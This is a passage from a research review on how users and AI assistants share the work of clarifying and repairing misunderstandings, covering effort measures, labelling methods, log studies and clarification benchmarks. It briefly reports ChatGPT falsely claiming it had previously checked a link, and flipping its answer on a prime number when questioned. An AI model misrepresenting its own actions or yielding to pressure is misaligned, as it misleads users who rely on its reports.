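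|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, then correct if wrong | 32.5 on average | 450 on average | 161 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Ask, then answer | 28 | 315 | 121 seconds | – |
| Write three full versions | 20 | 900 | 255 seconds | 134 seconds |

If these are the only policies available, asking takes the least combined effort whatever the value of λ, because it takes the user the least time and the assistant the fewest words. Guessing then shifts about 40 seconds of work onto the user for each request of this kind, and writing three versions shifts about 134 seconds.

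Counting only the words the user types, or only the user's turns, makes writing three versions look like the best policy and asking look worse. Both counts leave out reading, which takes up most of the user's time under every policy.

The result also depends on how people read. If the user could see that a guess was wrong after 60 words instead of 300, guessing would take about 131 seconds on average, only 10 more than asking. If each of the three versions had a clear heading and the user read only the right one, giving all three would take little more than 105 seconds, which is less than asking. Guessing could also be faster than asking if one interpretation were much more likely. The example leaves out time spent thinking and waiting.

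Imai and colleagues tested how much such choices affect their own results. They ranked sessions by a combination of quality and effort, and the rankings stayed similar when the weight on the agent's tokens varied between 0.5 and 2, with correlations of at least 0.77. At the speeds in the example, reading a word takes only a sixth as long as typing one, which implies a weight below that range. But they also tried counting only the user's tokens, which gives the agent's tokens a weight of zero, and the correlations among all their effort measures were still at least 0.70. Rankings of whole sessions therefore seem fairly robust, even though the choice of weight can reverse a comparison between particular policies.

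### Labelling the turns

Few logs record how long people spend typing and reading, so most studies work from the text. They usually begin by labelling the grounding acts in each turn. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues use nine labels, including clarification, follow-up, over-response and repair. They distinguish repair from *reformulation*, in which users reword a request because the first attempt failed.

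Clarification requests and follow-up questions are easy to confuse. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) describe a test from Benotti and Blackburn in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that puts "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K., do you mean the older one?" sounds awkward because the speaker claims to have understood and then asks what the other person meant, so it is probably a clarification request. "O.K., are you happy about the move?" sounds natural, so it is probably a follow-up question.

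People can apply such labels fairly consistently. In both studies, the researchers labelled a sample and discussed their disagreements, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, reached just over 0.7. They then had a language model label the rest and compared its labels with their own using the *F1 score*. This score combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect labeller scores 1. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 averaged 0.40 on clarification requests with no examples in its instructions and reached 0.85 with a few.

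The labeller in the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.67 on clarification requests and 0.74 on repairs. These scores are very uncertain because the test sample contained only seven clarification requests and ten repairs.

Rare acts suffer most from labelling errors. Suppose an assistant asks for clarification in 20 of 1,000 turns. A labeller finds 16 of these and wrongly marks 2% of the other turns, which adds about 20 false cases. The reported rate would be 3.6% instead of 2%, and more than half of the supposed questions would not be clarification requests at all. If researchers know the labeller's error rates from a large enough hand-labelled sample, they can correct the total:

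true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0356 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.02, which is the true rate. The correction fixes the rate but doesn't show which of the labels were correct.

### Counting effort up to acceptance

Labels show what kind of move each side made. To estimate effort, researchers can count the user's turns, the words the user writes, and the words the user has to read, from the first request until the user accepts an answer. Users accept an answer by, for example, thanking the assistant or taking a next step that depends on the answer.

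The count should include only work on the original aim. "Can you make it longer?" may mean the first answer missed the point, or that the user liked it and wanted more. Even work on the original aim isn't necessarily wasted. Imai and colleagues found that sessions requiring more effort tended to have better results when people wrote a survey of related research (a correlation of 0.55) and worse results when they made a data visualisation (−0.48). Comparing effort without holding quality equal would therefore penalise useful discussion in one task and miss wasted effort in the other.

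Questions from the assistant also vary in how much they ask of the user. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, compare an agent that asks a customer to confirm their only order with one that proposes a replacement product, which only the customer can approve. Each asks one question, but the first question was avoidable. They score each question as

cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

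where the last two terms run from 0 to 1. A language model rates how hard the question is to read and answer, and whether the agent needed the answer and could have found it elsewhere. To test the formula, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, people agreed with the formula 75% of the time about which conversation took more effort. A coin would get 50%, so the formula picks up something that a simple count misses, though it is still a rough guide.

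For each repair, researchers can record where the misunderstanding arose, who pointed it out, who corrected it and how many turns passed in between. In the exchange about JavaScript, the user both pointed out the mistake and corrected it.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, measure the effort of recovering from a misunderstanding by counting the extra interactions between an answer that the user rejects and the right one. Every question, check and further wrong proposal counts as one. This count can reveal a weakness in starting again. The assistant loses everything it had understood correctly along with the mistaken interpretation, and may have to ask for the same information again. Like any count of turns, the measure gives a one-word confirmation the same weight as a long explanation.

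Rates per turn and totals per session can give different impressions. Imai and colleagues ranked sessions by quality minus cost and compared the top and bottom quarters. Agents asked probing questions in 44% of their turns in the top quarter and 27% in the bottom quarter. But both quarters averaged 1.81 of these questions per session, and the rates differed because the top sessions were shorter. Users made 0.22 repairs per session in the top quarter and 0.83 in the bottom, but repairs add words, which lower a session's rank, so this difference partly follows from how the sessions were ranked. The figures are consistent with early questions preventing repairs, but can't establish that they do.

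Some users start a new conversation instead of repairing the current one. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues count a session as a restart if it begins by repairing or rewording a request that the same user made in the previous 30 minutes. This requires a user identifier, which only one of their three datasets had. The measure will also miss users who return after more than 30 minutes or take the request to a different assistant.

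### Replaying a conversation with another policy

A shift of effort onto the user is defined by a comparison between policies, but logs show only what happened under one. One way to make the comparison is to stop a recorded conversation just before one of the assistant's replies and have another model, or the same model with different instructions, write that reply.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues did this with 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people taught English, gave emotional support or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, a model received everything said so far and wrote its own version of the next message. The researchers then compared the model with the human expert in two ways. The *base rate* is how often each used a particular grounding act. Cohen's kappa measures whether they used it in the same places:

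κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because most turns contain no question. Suppose a person and a model each see the same 100 turns and ask a question in 10 of them, but both ask in only one turn. They agree on 82 turns, exactly the number expected by chance, so kappa is 0. If each still asks in 10 turns but both ask in five of the same ones, they agree on 90 turns and kappa is 0.44.

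Even two people don't agree very closely. The researchers asked therapists or counsellors to write the next message in 50 emotional-support conversations, and two people answered each one independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.36 for follow-up questions and 0.29 for acknowledgements. It was 0.48 for clarification requests, but the 100 messages contained only four. A model's score should be compared with these figures, not with perfect agreement (a kappa of 1).

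The two measures diverged when the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more questions. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the 28% for the original human supporters. Kappa for these questions rose from 0.12 to 0.26. The researchers call this a minimal gain, which seems harsh, since it closed more than half of the gap to the human pairs. Clarification requests, though, rose only from zero to about 1%, and their kappa ended slightly below zero, so the few that the model made weren't where people had made them.

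Kappa measures whether a model asks questions where people do, but not whether a question there would save effort. A person who types slowly may ask a question to avoid writing a long answer, whereas an assistant can write the answer with almost no effort. Supporters also often ask follow-up questions to show interest rather than to prevent mistakes.

Replaying one reply also doesn't show what the user would have done next. The recorded user was responding to a different message, so the rest of the transcript no longer fits. The later turns can still be useful, because a correction such as "I meant JavaScript" reveals what the user originally wanted. Researchers can give that information to a new participant, or to a user simulator, and let the conversation continue. But this only works for misunderstandings that someone corrected, which leaves out the ones nobody noticed.

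A simulator may also be more patient than a person, or give fuller answers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a 2026 comparison of simulated and real users, lists measures researchers can use to check for this. They include words per turn, the share of turns with three words or fewer, and the share that only acknowledge the previous message. If a simulator writes 30 words where real users write three, estimates of typing effort based on it will be badly wrong.

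### Effort that leaves no trace

Clark and Brennan point out that when someone doesn't answer an email, the sender can't tell whether the other person received, read or understood it. Researchers have the same problem with a user who stops writing. The user may have got what they needed or given up, so a short conversation is poor evidence of success. One participant in the study of *MonitrLLM*, a 2026 system that collects conversations together with users' own judgements of them, stopped after a long coding session because "it was too much work to continue". Conversations that users judged to have failed averaged 6.11 user turns, compared with 3.12 for successful ones, but the median failure had only four.

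Counting turns can also miss the effort users make before the first message. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, a 2026 study, four participants took an average of 6.25 turns when they used an assistant as usual. They then used a system that asked them questions and wrote the request for them, and each needed only one turn. That count leaves out the work of answering the questions, so the drop in turns overstates how much effort they saved.

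Experienced users may do something similar on their own, adding details to every request because they have learned that the assistant won't ask. Typing four details of five words each would take 30 seconds at the speed in the example above, even if only one of them turned out to matter. The transcript would show only a clear request and a good answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a 2026 study of how people evaluate language models, logged some of the evidence a transcript leaves out, including keystrokes, backspaces, edits to earlier messages and switches between conversations.

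A transcript also doesn't show whether the user checked the answer, since people may compare a summary with the original, run a program or search for a second opinion outside the chat. *Is That Clear?*, a 2026 study of clarifying questions, raises the possibility that answering such questions makes users feel better understood and so less inclined to check what comes next, even if it contains errors. If so, an assistant that asks them could appear to save effort partly because users had stopped doing checks they still needed to do.

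Asking users to rate the conversation only partly solves these problems. Imai and colleagues found that only one of six kinds of rating, overall satisfaction, was reliably lower when sessions of equal quality took users more effort. Confidence in the result was higher in these sessions, perhaps because people trust something more when they have worked on it. Users can say whether they gave up, but their ratings are a poor measure of how much effort they put in.

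### Choosing people to compare with

Studies that compare AI assistants with people often compare different tasks as well. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues compared logs from two AI chat services with MultiWOZ, a collection of typed dialogues in which one person plays an assistant and helps another with tasks such as booking hotels and trains. A hotel booking requires dates and the number of guests, so the person playing the assistant has to ask for these if they are missing, whereas a request for a poem or an explanation of a formula may not require any questions. The researchers acknowledge that such differences make direct comparisons difficult.

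The people in a comparison may also have different information or aims from the assistant. In the replayed conversations of the 2023 study, the original teachers and supporters probably knew things that weren't in the transcript, so the researchers recruited new people to work from the same text as the model. A persuader may ask questions to get a donation rather than to understand the other person. A better comparison would give people and assistants the same tasks and information in the same chat window.

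Even then, people are a useful reference point but not the standard. An assistant can write and search with much less effort than a person, so the policy that minimizes the combined effort of user and assistant may have the assistant do more unseen work than any human helper would, and possibly ask fewer questions.

### A protocol for measuring cost shifting

The following experiment would measure cost shifting directly, with safeguards against the problems above.

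1. **Set the tasks and the standard of quality.** Give participants goals that include details only they know, and let them write their own requests. Include some tasks whose requests will probably be clear, where needless questions should count against an assistant. Write a checklist for a good result before collecting any data. If the aim is for participants to learn something, test what they have learned.

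2. **Choose the policies.** Use one model throughout, and compare its normal behaviour with instructions to answer at once, to ask when a request is ambiguous, and to offer several labelled versions. Let it look for missing details in the participant's files under at least one policy. Add a group of people who do the assistant's job in the same chat window. Assign participants to policies at random.

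3. **Record the whole effort.** Start the clock when participants receive the task, not when they send the first message. Log typing, deletions, scrolling, waiting and any new conversations, with the participants' consent. Have them check the answer in the same browser so that checking time is included. If they give up on the assistant, let them finish the task some other way and count that time too.

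4. **Divide the record into episodes.** An episode runs from the start of a task until the participant accepts a result or the time runs out. Join restarted conversations to the original episode, and confirm by hand that they had the same aim.

5. **Label the grounding acts.** Have two people who don't know which policy they are looking at label a sample with at least 100 clarification requests and 100 repairs. Report kappa and the F1 score for each act separately. Use an automatic labeller for the rest only if it does well on the rare acts, and correct its rates for known errors. For each repair, note who started it, who completed it and how many turns it took.

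6. **Calculate the costs.** Report the user's seconds of drafting, reading, waiting, correcting and checking separately before adding them up as U. Include hidden reasoning and searches in A. Repeat the analysis with several values of λ, including zero.

7. **Judge the results.** Have people who don't know the policy compare each result with the checklist and the participant's private goal. This will catch misunderstandings that the participant missed. Ask participants whether they got what they wanted and what they did to check it.

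8. **Find the cheapest policy and subtract.** For each type of task, use half of the participants to find the policy with the lowest average joint cost among those that meet the standard of quality. Use the other half to estimate how much more user effort the model's normal behaviour takes. Choosing and measuring on the same people would make the winner look better than it is, because part of its lead would be luck. Calculate the margin of error by resampling participants and not individual episodes, since one person's episodes tend to resemble each other.

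The estimate is limited by the set of policies tested, because there may be a better one that nobody tried. Researchers who have only existing logs can still divide them into episodes, label the turns and replay single replies. This gives them the rates at which each side asks, corrects and starts again. They can use those rates to infer a shift of effort onto the user, but not to measure it in seconds.

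## Who clarifies and who corrects in recorded conversations

Shaikh and colleagues compared three collections of English conversations in a 2025 study to see which side asks questions and which makes corrections. They took 55,344 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers study their conversations, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI's models. The other 490 came from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays a booking assistant.

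They sorted grounding acts into three groups:

- Advancing acts treat the last turn as understood. They include relevant next turns, acknowledgements and follow-up questions.
- Disambiguating acts come when a participant is unsure. They are clarifications and over-responses.
- Addressing acts respond to a misunderstanding that has already surfaced. They are repairs, reformulations and restarts.

Over-responses belong with clarifications because an assistant can handle an unclear request by asking what the user meant or by answering more than the user asked.

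GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns. On 108 messages the researchers had labelled by hand, its F1 scores averaged 0.75, with 0.80 for follow-up questions and 0.76 for over-responses. Its labels for clarifications and repairs are less certain, so small differences in those rates mean little.

| Measure | AI assistant (WildChat and Bing Chat) | Human assistant (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
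| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that repair | 18% | 3% |
| User's turns that reformulate | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant's turns that over-respond | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

### Where the difference lies

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, where "humans" means the models' users. In MultiWOZ, where people did the assistant's job for other people making bookings, the human assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. The gap between users and assistants is larger for AI assistants only because their users clarified twice as often as the people making bookings. The study therefore gives no evidence that models ask for clarification less often than human assistants.

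Follow-up questions show a much larger difference, and some serve the same purpose as clarification requests. If a customer asks for a table on Friday, the assistant might reply, "For how many people?" By the "O.K." test this is a follow-up question, since "O.K., for how many people?" sounds natural. But it also prevents a wrong booking. Much of human assistants' effort to avoid mistakes probably went into questions like this one.

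The ratio of 15.6 also depends on how often users ask for more. Someone who gets a story in five seconds can easily ask for a longer one, and then for one with a different ending. Users would send many such follow-ups even if the assistant asked every clarifying question it should.

How users' corrections divide between repairs and reformulations is somewhat uncertain. Shaikh and colleagues write that restarts were more common than repairs within a conversation. This is hard to reconcile with their figures, in which restarts made up 10.7% of sessions among WildChat users with more than one conversation and repairs made up 18% of user turns. They may have swapped the figures for repair and reformulation. Either way, the two together make up about 23% of users' turns with AI assistants and 7% with human assistants.

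The gap is widest in over-responses, and it is too wide for labelling errors to explain. A person who types every word has a good reason to stop once they have answered the question.

### Restaurant and hotel bookings as a baseline

Some of the gap in follow-up questions is probably because bookings require details such as dates. Models would probably ask more questions too if they mostly handled room bookings.

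The task also affects how often users correct the assistant. An assistant can misunderstand a request for a cheap hotel with parking in only a few ways, whereas a cover letter can go wrong in tone, length, emphasis and much else. The MultiWOZ users were also crowd workers acting out their requests, so they had less reason to object to a nearly right result than someone about to send a cover letter to an employer. Some of the difference between 7% and 23% must come from the tasks and the users' motives, but the study can't show how much.

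Even the questions people ask each other depend on what the task requires. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines a game in which one player tells another what to build from coloured blocks. The builders asked about details they needed to place the blocks, such as the colour or whether a row should run diagonally, and their questions had little to do with whether the wording was ambiguous. The rate of questions in one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the right rate for another.

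Creative work shows a similar imbalance between users and AI assistants, though without a human assistant for comparison. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), users of a personalised assistant tried to fix a problem of understanding in 8.9% of their turns, and the assistant did so in 1.5% of its own. A generic assistant made more of these attempts than the personalised one, mainly because it asked more clarifying questions. It may have had more to ask because it knew less about the user.

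### Repeated corrections

Shaikh and colleagues also found that corrections tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn would address a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 if the previous one had too. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. The researchers describe this as failures compounding, which suggests that one misunderstanding helps cause the next.

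But the same pattern would appear if some conversations were simply harder than others. Suppose users correct the assistant in 40% of their turns in the most difficult fifth of conversations, and in 5% of their turns in the rest. The overall correction rate is then 12%, but the chance of a second correction right after a first is 28%, because most corrections come from the difficult conversations. This happens even though corrections have no effect on later turns. Advancing acts also came in runs, rising from 0.32 to 0.47 in WildChat, as they would if conversations differed in difficulty. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments on how assistants respond to a correction.

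### Logs from 2026

WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and assistants have improved a lot since. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had a model label the conversations and gave the researchers only totals for groups of conversations.

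The labelling model marked *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user left something out and the assistant misread the request. In another 18.8%, the user's incomplete request was the only cause. Incomplete requests therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations. Most of the remaining friction came from things the assistant couldn't do or had made up.

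Users often tried to fix problems themselves, making repairs in 49.7% of the conversations with friction and rewording their requests in 22.3%. Repairs were clearly productive in 61.8% of cases. Restarts were rare, at 0.8%, but this counts only restarts within the same thread.

These figures confirm that users were still making many corrections in 2026, but can't show whether corrections have become less common. The 2025 study counted turns, whereas Shao and colleagues counted conversations and defined repair more broadly, to include pasting in a text that the assistant couldn't open. They also coded only what users did about friction, so they have no matching figure for how often Claude asked a question or caught its own mistake.

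The researchers checked each type of label on ten WildChat conversations, where the model at first agreed with them 56% of the time. They then revised its instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they used these same conversations to make the revisions, the perfect agreement is weak evidence that the model labels new conversations accurately.

Corrections are also common when assistants work with files and other tools. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. More than half of the corrections it sorted by type were about context the assistant had lost.

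Assistants may also be asking more clarifying questions than they used to. *Is That Clear?* calls them increasingly common and cites the documentation for OpenAI's research tool and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Features of two products don't show that ordinary chat has changed, but they are a reason not to assume the 2% rate still holds.

### The Rifts benchmark

Controlled tests can show whether a model asks a clarifying question when a request calls for one. Shaikh and colleagues built Rifts, a test of 1,740 prompts, each the first request in a WildChat conversation. They chose the prompts using a small model, the *forecaster*, which they trained to predict from the request alone what the user would do in the next turn. The prompts fall into four roughly equal groups, according to whether the user was likely to build on the answer, address a misunderstanding, clarify something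 or do none of these.

The forecaster wasn't very accurate. Its average AUC was 0.61, which means that if one request led to a certain kind of turn and another didn't, the forecaster scored the first higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompts in Rifts are better than this suggests, because the researchers kept only those whose forecasts had come true and chose the ones with the most confident forecasts.

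A model taking the test writes one reply to each prompt. It should ask for clarification if the user was likely to address a misunderstanding or clarify something, ask a follow-up question if the user was likely to build on the answer, and do neither for prompts in the fourth group. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, while choosing at random among the three kinds of reply would score 33%. The models gave the right kind of reply to 96% of the prompts that needed no question and 2% of the prompts that needed one.

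The below-chance scores mean that these models almost never asked a question in their first reply. Only 139 of the 578 prompts in the test set need no question, so a model that never asked one would score 24%. A model that did the same on a test made up mostly of clear requests would score high.

How bad that behaviour is depends on whether the other prompts need a clarifying question. Some obviously do, such as "I need to remove a heart" or code pasted in with no instructions. But the prompts that supposedly call for clarification also include "What causes tailbone pain?", which an assistant could reasonably answer with a short list of common causes. Another asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. An assistant needs recent results to answer that, but the user isn't the best source for them, and a current assistant could search the web.

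Each label also depends on what happened in one conversation. A user may have corrected the assistant because the request was unclear, or because an older model gave a bad answer to a clear request. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasters learned which requests caused trouble for the GPT models behind WildChat. The scoring gives no credit for a brief answer with stated assumptions, even where reading one would take the user less effort than answering a clarifying question.

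The researchers also added an instruction to ask a question whenever the forecaster predicted that one was needed. This brought Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 54%, so the model was evidently able to ask questions. But the score probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere, because a forecaster of the same design had chosen the test prompts.

Models that don't ask for clarification may still be able to tell that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also wrongly flagged many clear ones. When the models were simply given the questions, even the one that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5%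 of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, but they didn't test this.

### Deciding whether to ask again

Rifts covers only a model's first reply. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested what models do after a clarifying question. They paired each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with a suitable question and had a user simulator answer every question in six ways: precisely, vaguely, off the subject, with a contradiction, with a factual error, and by refusing to say more. The model then had to answer the request or ask again. The benchmark counts answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again as correct after the other four.

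| Model | Correct after a precise reply | Correct after the four poor replies | Correct after a refusal | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 81% | 41% | 72% |
| o3 | 56% | 68% | 57% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 93% | 15% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 94% | 36% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 45% | 73% | 58% |
| *Always asking again* | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

Qwen 2.5 7B answered too soon, which Luo and colleagues conclude models do consistently, but several of the larger models made the opposite mistake and asked too many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question after 63% of the precise replies, which had already given exactly the detail it needed, and after 64% of refusals. These extra questions would waste a real user's time.

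The ten models also chose to ask far more often than in Rifts, between 53% and 89% of the time when given the opening request. This is probably because the test made them choose between asking and answering, whereas an ordinary request doesn't mention the option of asking.

Another of the paper's conclusions is that models get worse as a dialogue goes on. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 78% on the first turn, 57% on the second and 56% on the third. But a dialogue seems to count as correct only if the model has made the right choice on every turn so far. For all ten models, the second-turn figure is within a percentage point of the first-turn figure multiplied by the model's average over the six replies. GPT-4.1's average is 72%, and 72% of 78% is 56%. A score calculated like this can only fall as the same dialogues continue, even if the model's judgement stays equally good.

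### Tests of 2026 models

There appear to be no published Rifts scores for models released in 2026. The closest substitute is *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from earlier in the year. It used a simulated user who had one interpretation of an ambiguous request in mind and revealed a detail only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. The requests were factual questions, database queries and instructions for drawing charts.

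Without instructions about ambiguity, both models usually answered straight away. The researchers call a conversation *clean* if it contains no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. Only 30–32% of conversations about factual questions were clean, as were 36–38% of those about database queries and 19–20% of those about charts.

The test's design keeps these numbers low. Dutta and colleagues created a separate simulated user for every interpretation of a request, and the factual questions had 3.2 interpretations on average. A model that always answered with one interpretation would satisfy about 31% of these users at the first attempt, however sensible its choice. Real users don't divide evenly among the interpretations, so a good guess would succeed more often in practice. The test's design doesn't fully explain the results for charts, where always choosing one valid interpretation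 would satisfy about 33% of users.

The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity. On the factual questions, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the model repeated a question, or asked about something the user had already settled, 1.8 times per conversation. The share of clean conversations fell to 25% for these questions and also fell for database queries, but it rose from 20% to 30% for charts.

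More detailed instructions, based on mistakes in earlier conversations, gave the best results in all three tasks, with 39%, 45% and 32% of conversations clean. By 2026, then, a developer could easily get a leading model to ask more questions, but it was harder to get the model to ask the right ones and stop asking after that.

### How users learn to write requests

Users can also make up for an assistant that rarely asks for clarification by giving it more information at the start. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, looked for signs of this in 211,414 opening requests that 18,964 WildChat users wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. They left out simple factual questions and divided each request into the task, any supporting context, any role the user assigned to the model, and the remaining wording.

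To see how habits changed, the researchers focused on 2,092 people who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. In their first conversations, these users mostly gave the model a bare task, or two tasks joined together. By the twentieth, bare tasks were much less common, though still a major type, and more requests combined a task with context. As users gained experience, each new request also resembled their previous one more closely in form. This pattern was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's requests.

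One explanation is that people learned from bad answers what to include, which would mean they were putting some of the effort once spent on fixing misunderstandings into wording their requests.

The study can't establish this, because it didn't measure whether the fuller requests got better results. Context includes any text the user wants the model to work on, so someone who began by asking for poems and later pasted in reports to summarise would show the same change. The service also introduced new models during the period. People who found it too much work to get a good answer may have left before their twentieth conversation.

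Users did save effort in another way. Zhu and colleagues compared users' requests to a model with requests that people made to each other on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. People writing to a model framed their requests with fewer and less varied words. They could skip much of the politeness and explanation that a stranger would expect.

Shao and colleagues found that most users in the 2026 conversations with Claude began with a vague, high-level goal. When more was at stake, users put in extra effort mainly by continuing the conversation for longer. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones, but the score for how precisely users worded their requests was only 21% higher.

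A smaller study shows what people add when their first question falls short. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who were using an AI agent to search the scientific literature. In 203 conversations, these users reworded their question after seeing an answer, and in 176 of them (87%) the final version contained new information. Users had most often left out the scope of the question, such as a time period or population (45% of the 176), followed by the precise technical term (37%) and their preferences for the answer (33%).

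An assistant could have asked about the time period or preferred format before answering. But a newcomer to a subject may not know the right technical term until it appears in the first answer. In those cases the first answer helped the user work out what to ask, and a question at the start might not have saved any effort.

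## What assistants do when a misunderstanding has to be repaired

An assistant will sometimes misread even a carefully worded request, and someone then has to repair the misunderstanding. A repair has five steps: something causes trouble, someone notices it, someone starts the repair, someone fixes the problem, and both sides confirm that the fix worked.

*Performance without understanding*, by the sociologists Pütz and Esposito (2024), gives an example from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The user wrote, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The word "it" could mean either object. A human listener might have asked "The violin?", but ChatGPT sympathised about the violin and remarked that violins are delicate.

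That left the user to notice the mistake, which was easy because the reply named the violin. People share this step more evenly, since listeners who sense a problem often say so before they answer. The user also had to start the repair, and wrote, "No, I did not mean the violin, the bottle broke". People also start most repairs of their own words when talking to each other, but usually in the same turn, before anyone has answered the wrong question. Chat users can reword a message before sending it, so the repairs in the transcript tend to come after a complete answer.

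The user and ChatGPT both helped repair the misunderstanding. The user said which object had broken, and ChatGPT apologised and wrote a new reply about the bottle. A person in ChatGPT's place might have needed to say only "Oh, the bottle."

The user also has to check whether the fix worked, and an apology from the assistant is poor evidence that it did. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) describes a WildChat user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop. ChatGPT kept apologising and sending wrong links until the user replied, "I have to find it myself." ChatGPT then suggested that the link had changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Erdal analysed 24 conversations chosen because users had challenged errors over several turns, so the sample doesn't show how often repairs fail. An assistant that can search the web could now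 test a link before sending it.

### Repair without understanding

Pütz and Esposito argue that ChatGPT takes part in repairs without understanding what is being repaired. People remember how they interpreted their partner and can go back and revise that interpretation. A chatbot receives the whole conversation again with each new message, as one long text, and generates a continuation. On their account, the model uses whatever the user's correction supplies, without keeping other possible readings of the user's words or reassessing its earlier replies.

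Pütz and Esposito edited the correction about the violin and compared ChatGPT's replies. In one version, the user wrote that "the other thing broke" and left pieces of glass. ChatGPT replied that it sounded as if someone had dropped a bottle. It had identified the right object but got the event wrong, because the user had dropped the violin. In another version, the user didn't object and only mentioned the glass. ChatGPT switched to the bottle without acknowledging that it had said something different before. Pütz and Esposito conclude that when ChatGPT got the story right, it did so by accident, because of the exact wording of the correction.

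In another of their conversations, the user asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. ChatGPT said no. When the user asked "Are you sure?", it changed its answer to yes, and when the user asked again, it went back to no.

But people depend on their partners' feedback too. Someone who has misunderstood usually can't tell, because the wrong reading seems right to them. Pütz and Esposito themselves cite work by Schegloff on how people discover misunderstandings from each other's replies. In the exchange about valuing a property, for example, the listener answered the wrong question and needed the speaker to say so. If needing a correction showed a lack of understanding, people would lack it too. The division of work depends on who has to supply the feedback and how often.

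The transcripts can't settle that, because they contain one reply to each wording, from a model that is now several generations old. Pütz and Esposito also mention in a note that when they continued the conversation about 9791, ChatGPT returned to the right answer and stuck to it. They recommend teaching users to communicate productively with chatbots rather than trying to teach machines to understand, which would leave users with even more of the work.

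### Repair over four turns

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) studied how often models flagged trouble themselves and how they reacted when a user raised it. They gave five models 2,511 solvable mathematics problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows, with −6 crayons and −21 pencils in each.

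After each answer, the researchers continued the conversation in three separate ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its particular answer, or suggested a wrong answer with "Shouldn't it be 36?" The first two resemble the way people often start a repair, by pointing to the problem and leaving the other person to fix it.

In the table below, the first three result columns cover the unsolvable problems and the last covers the solvable ones. Ranges show how results varied with the follow-up question.

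| Model | Said there was no answer | Wrong answers that mentioned the flaw | Wrong answers corrected when questioned | Right answers dropped when questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 60% | about 5–10% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 70% | 13–46% | about 2% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 42% | about 5–10% | 0–3% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 47% | about 20–30% | 8–37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 18% | 53% | 45–52% | 31–43% |

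Every model answered more than half of the unsolvable problems, but the scoring counts some helpful replies as wrong. GPT-4o pointed out that the negative numbers in Faye's problem suggested a mistake, treated them as positive and answered 96. A user who had mistyped the numbers would have got both a warning and a usable answer. If such replies count as flagging the trouble, Claude flagged it in about 82% of the unsolvable problems, GPT-4o in 77% and DeepSeek's model in 62%. These figures are rough, because the automatic labeller that detected the warnings was only 75% accurate.

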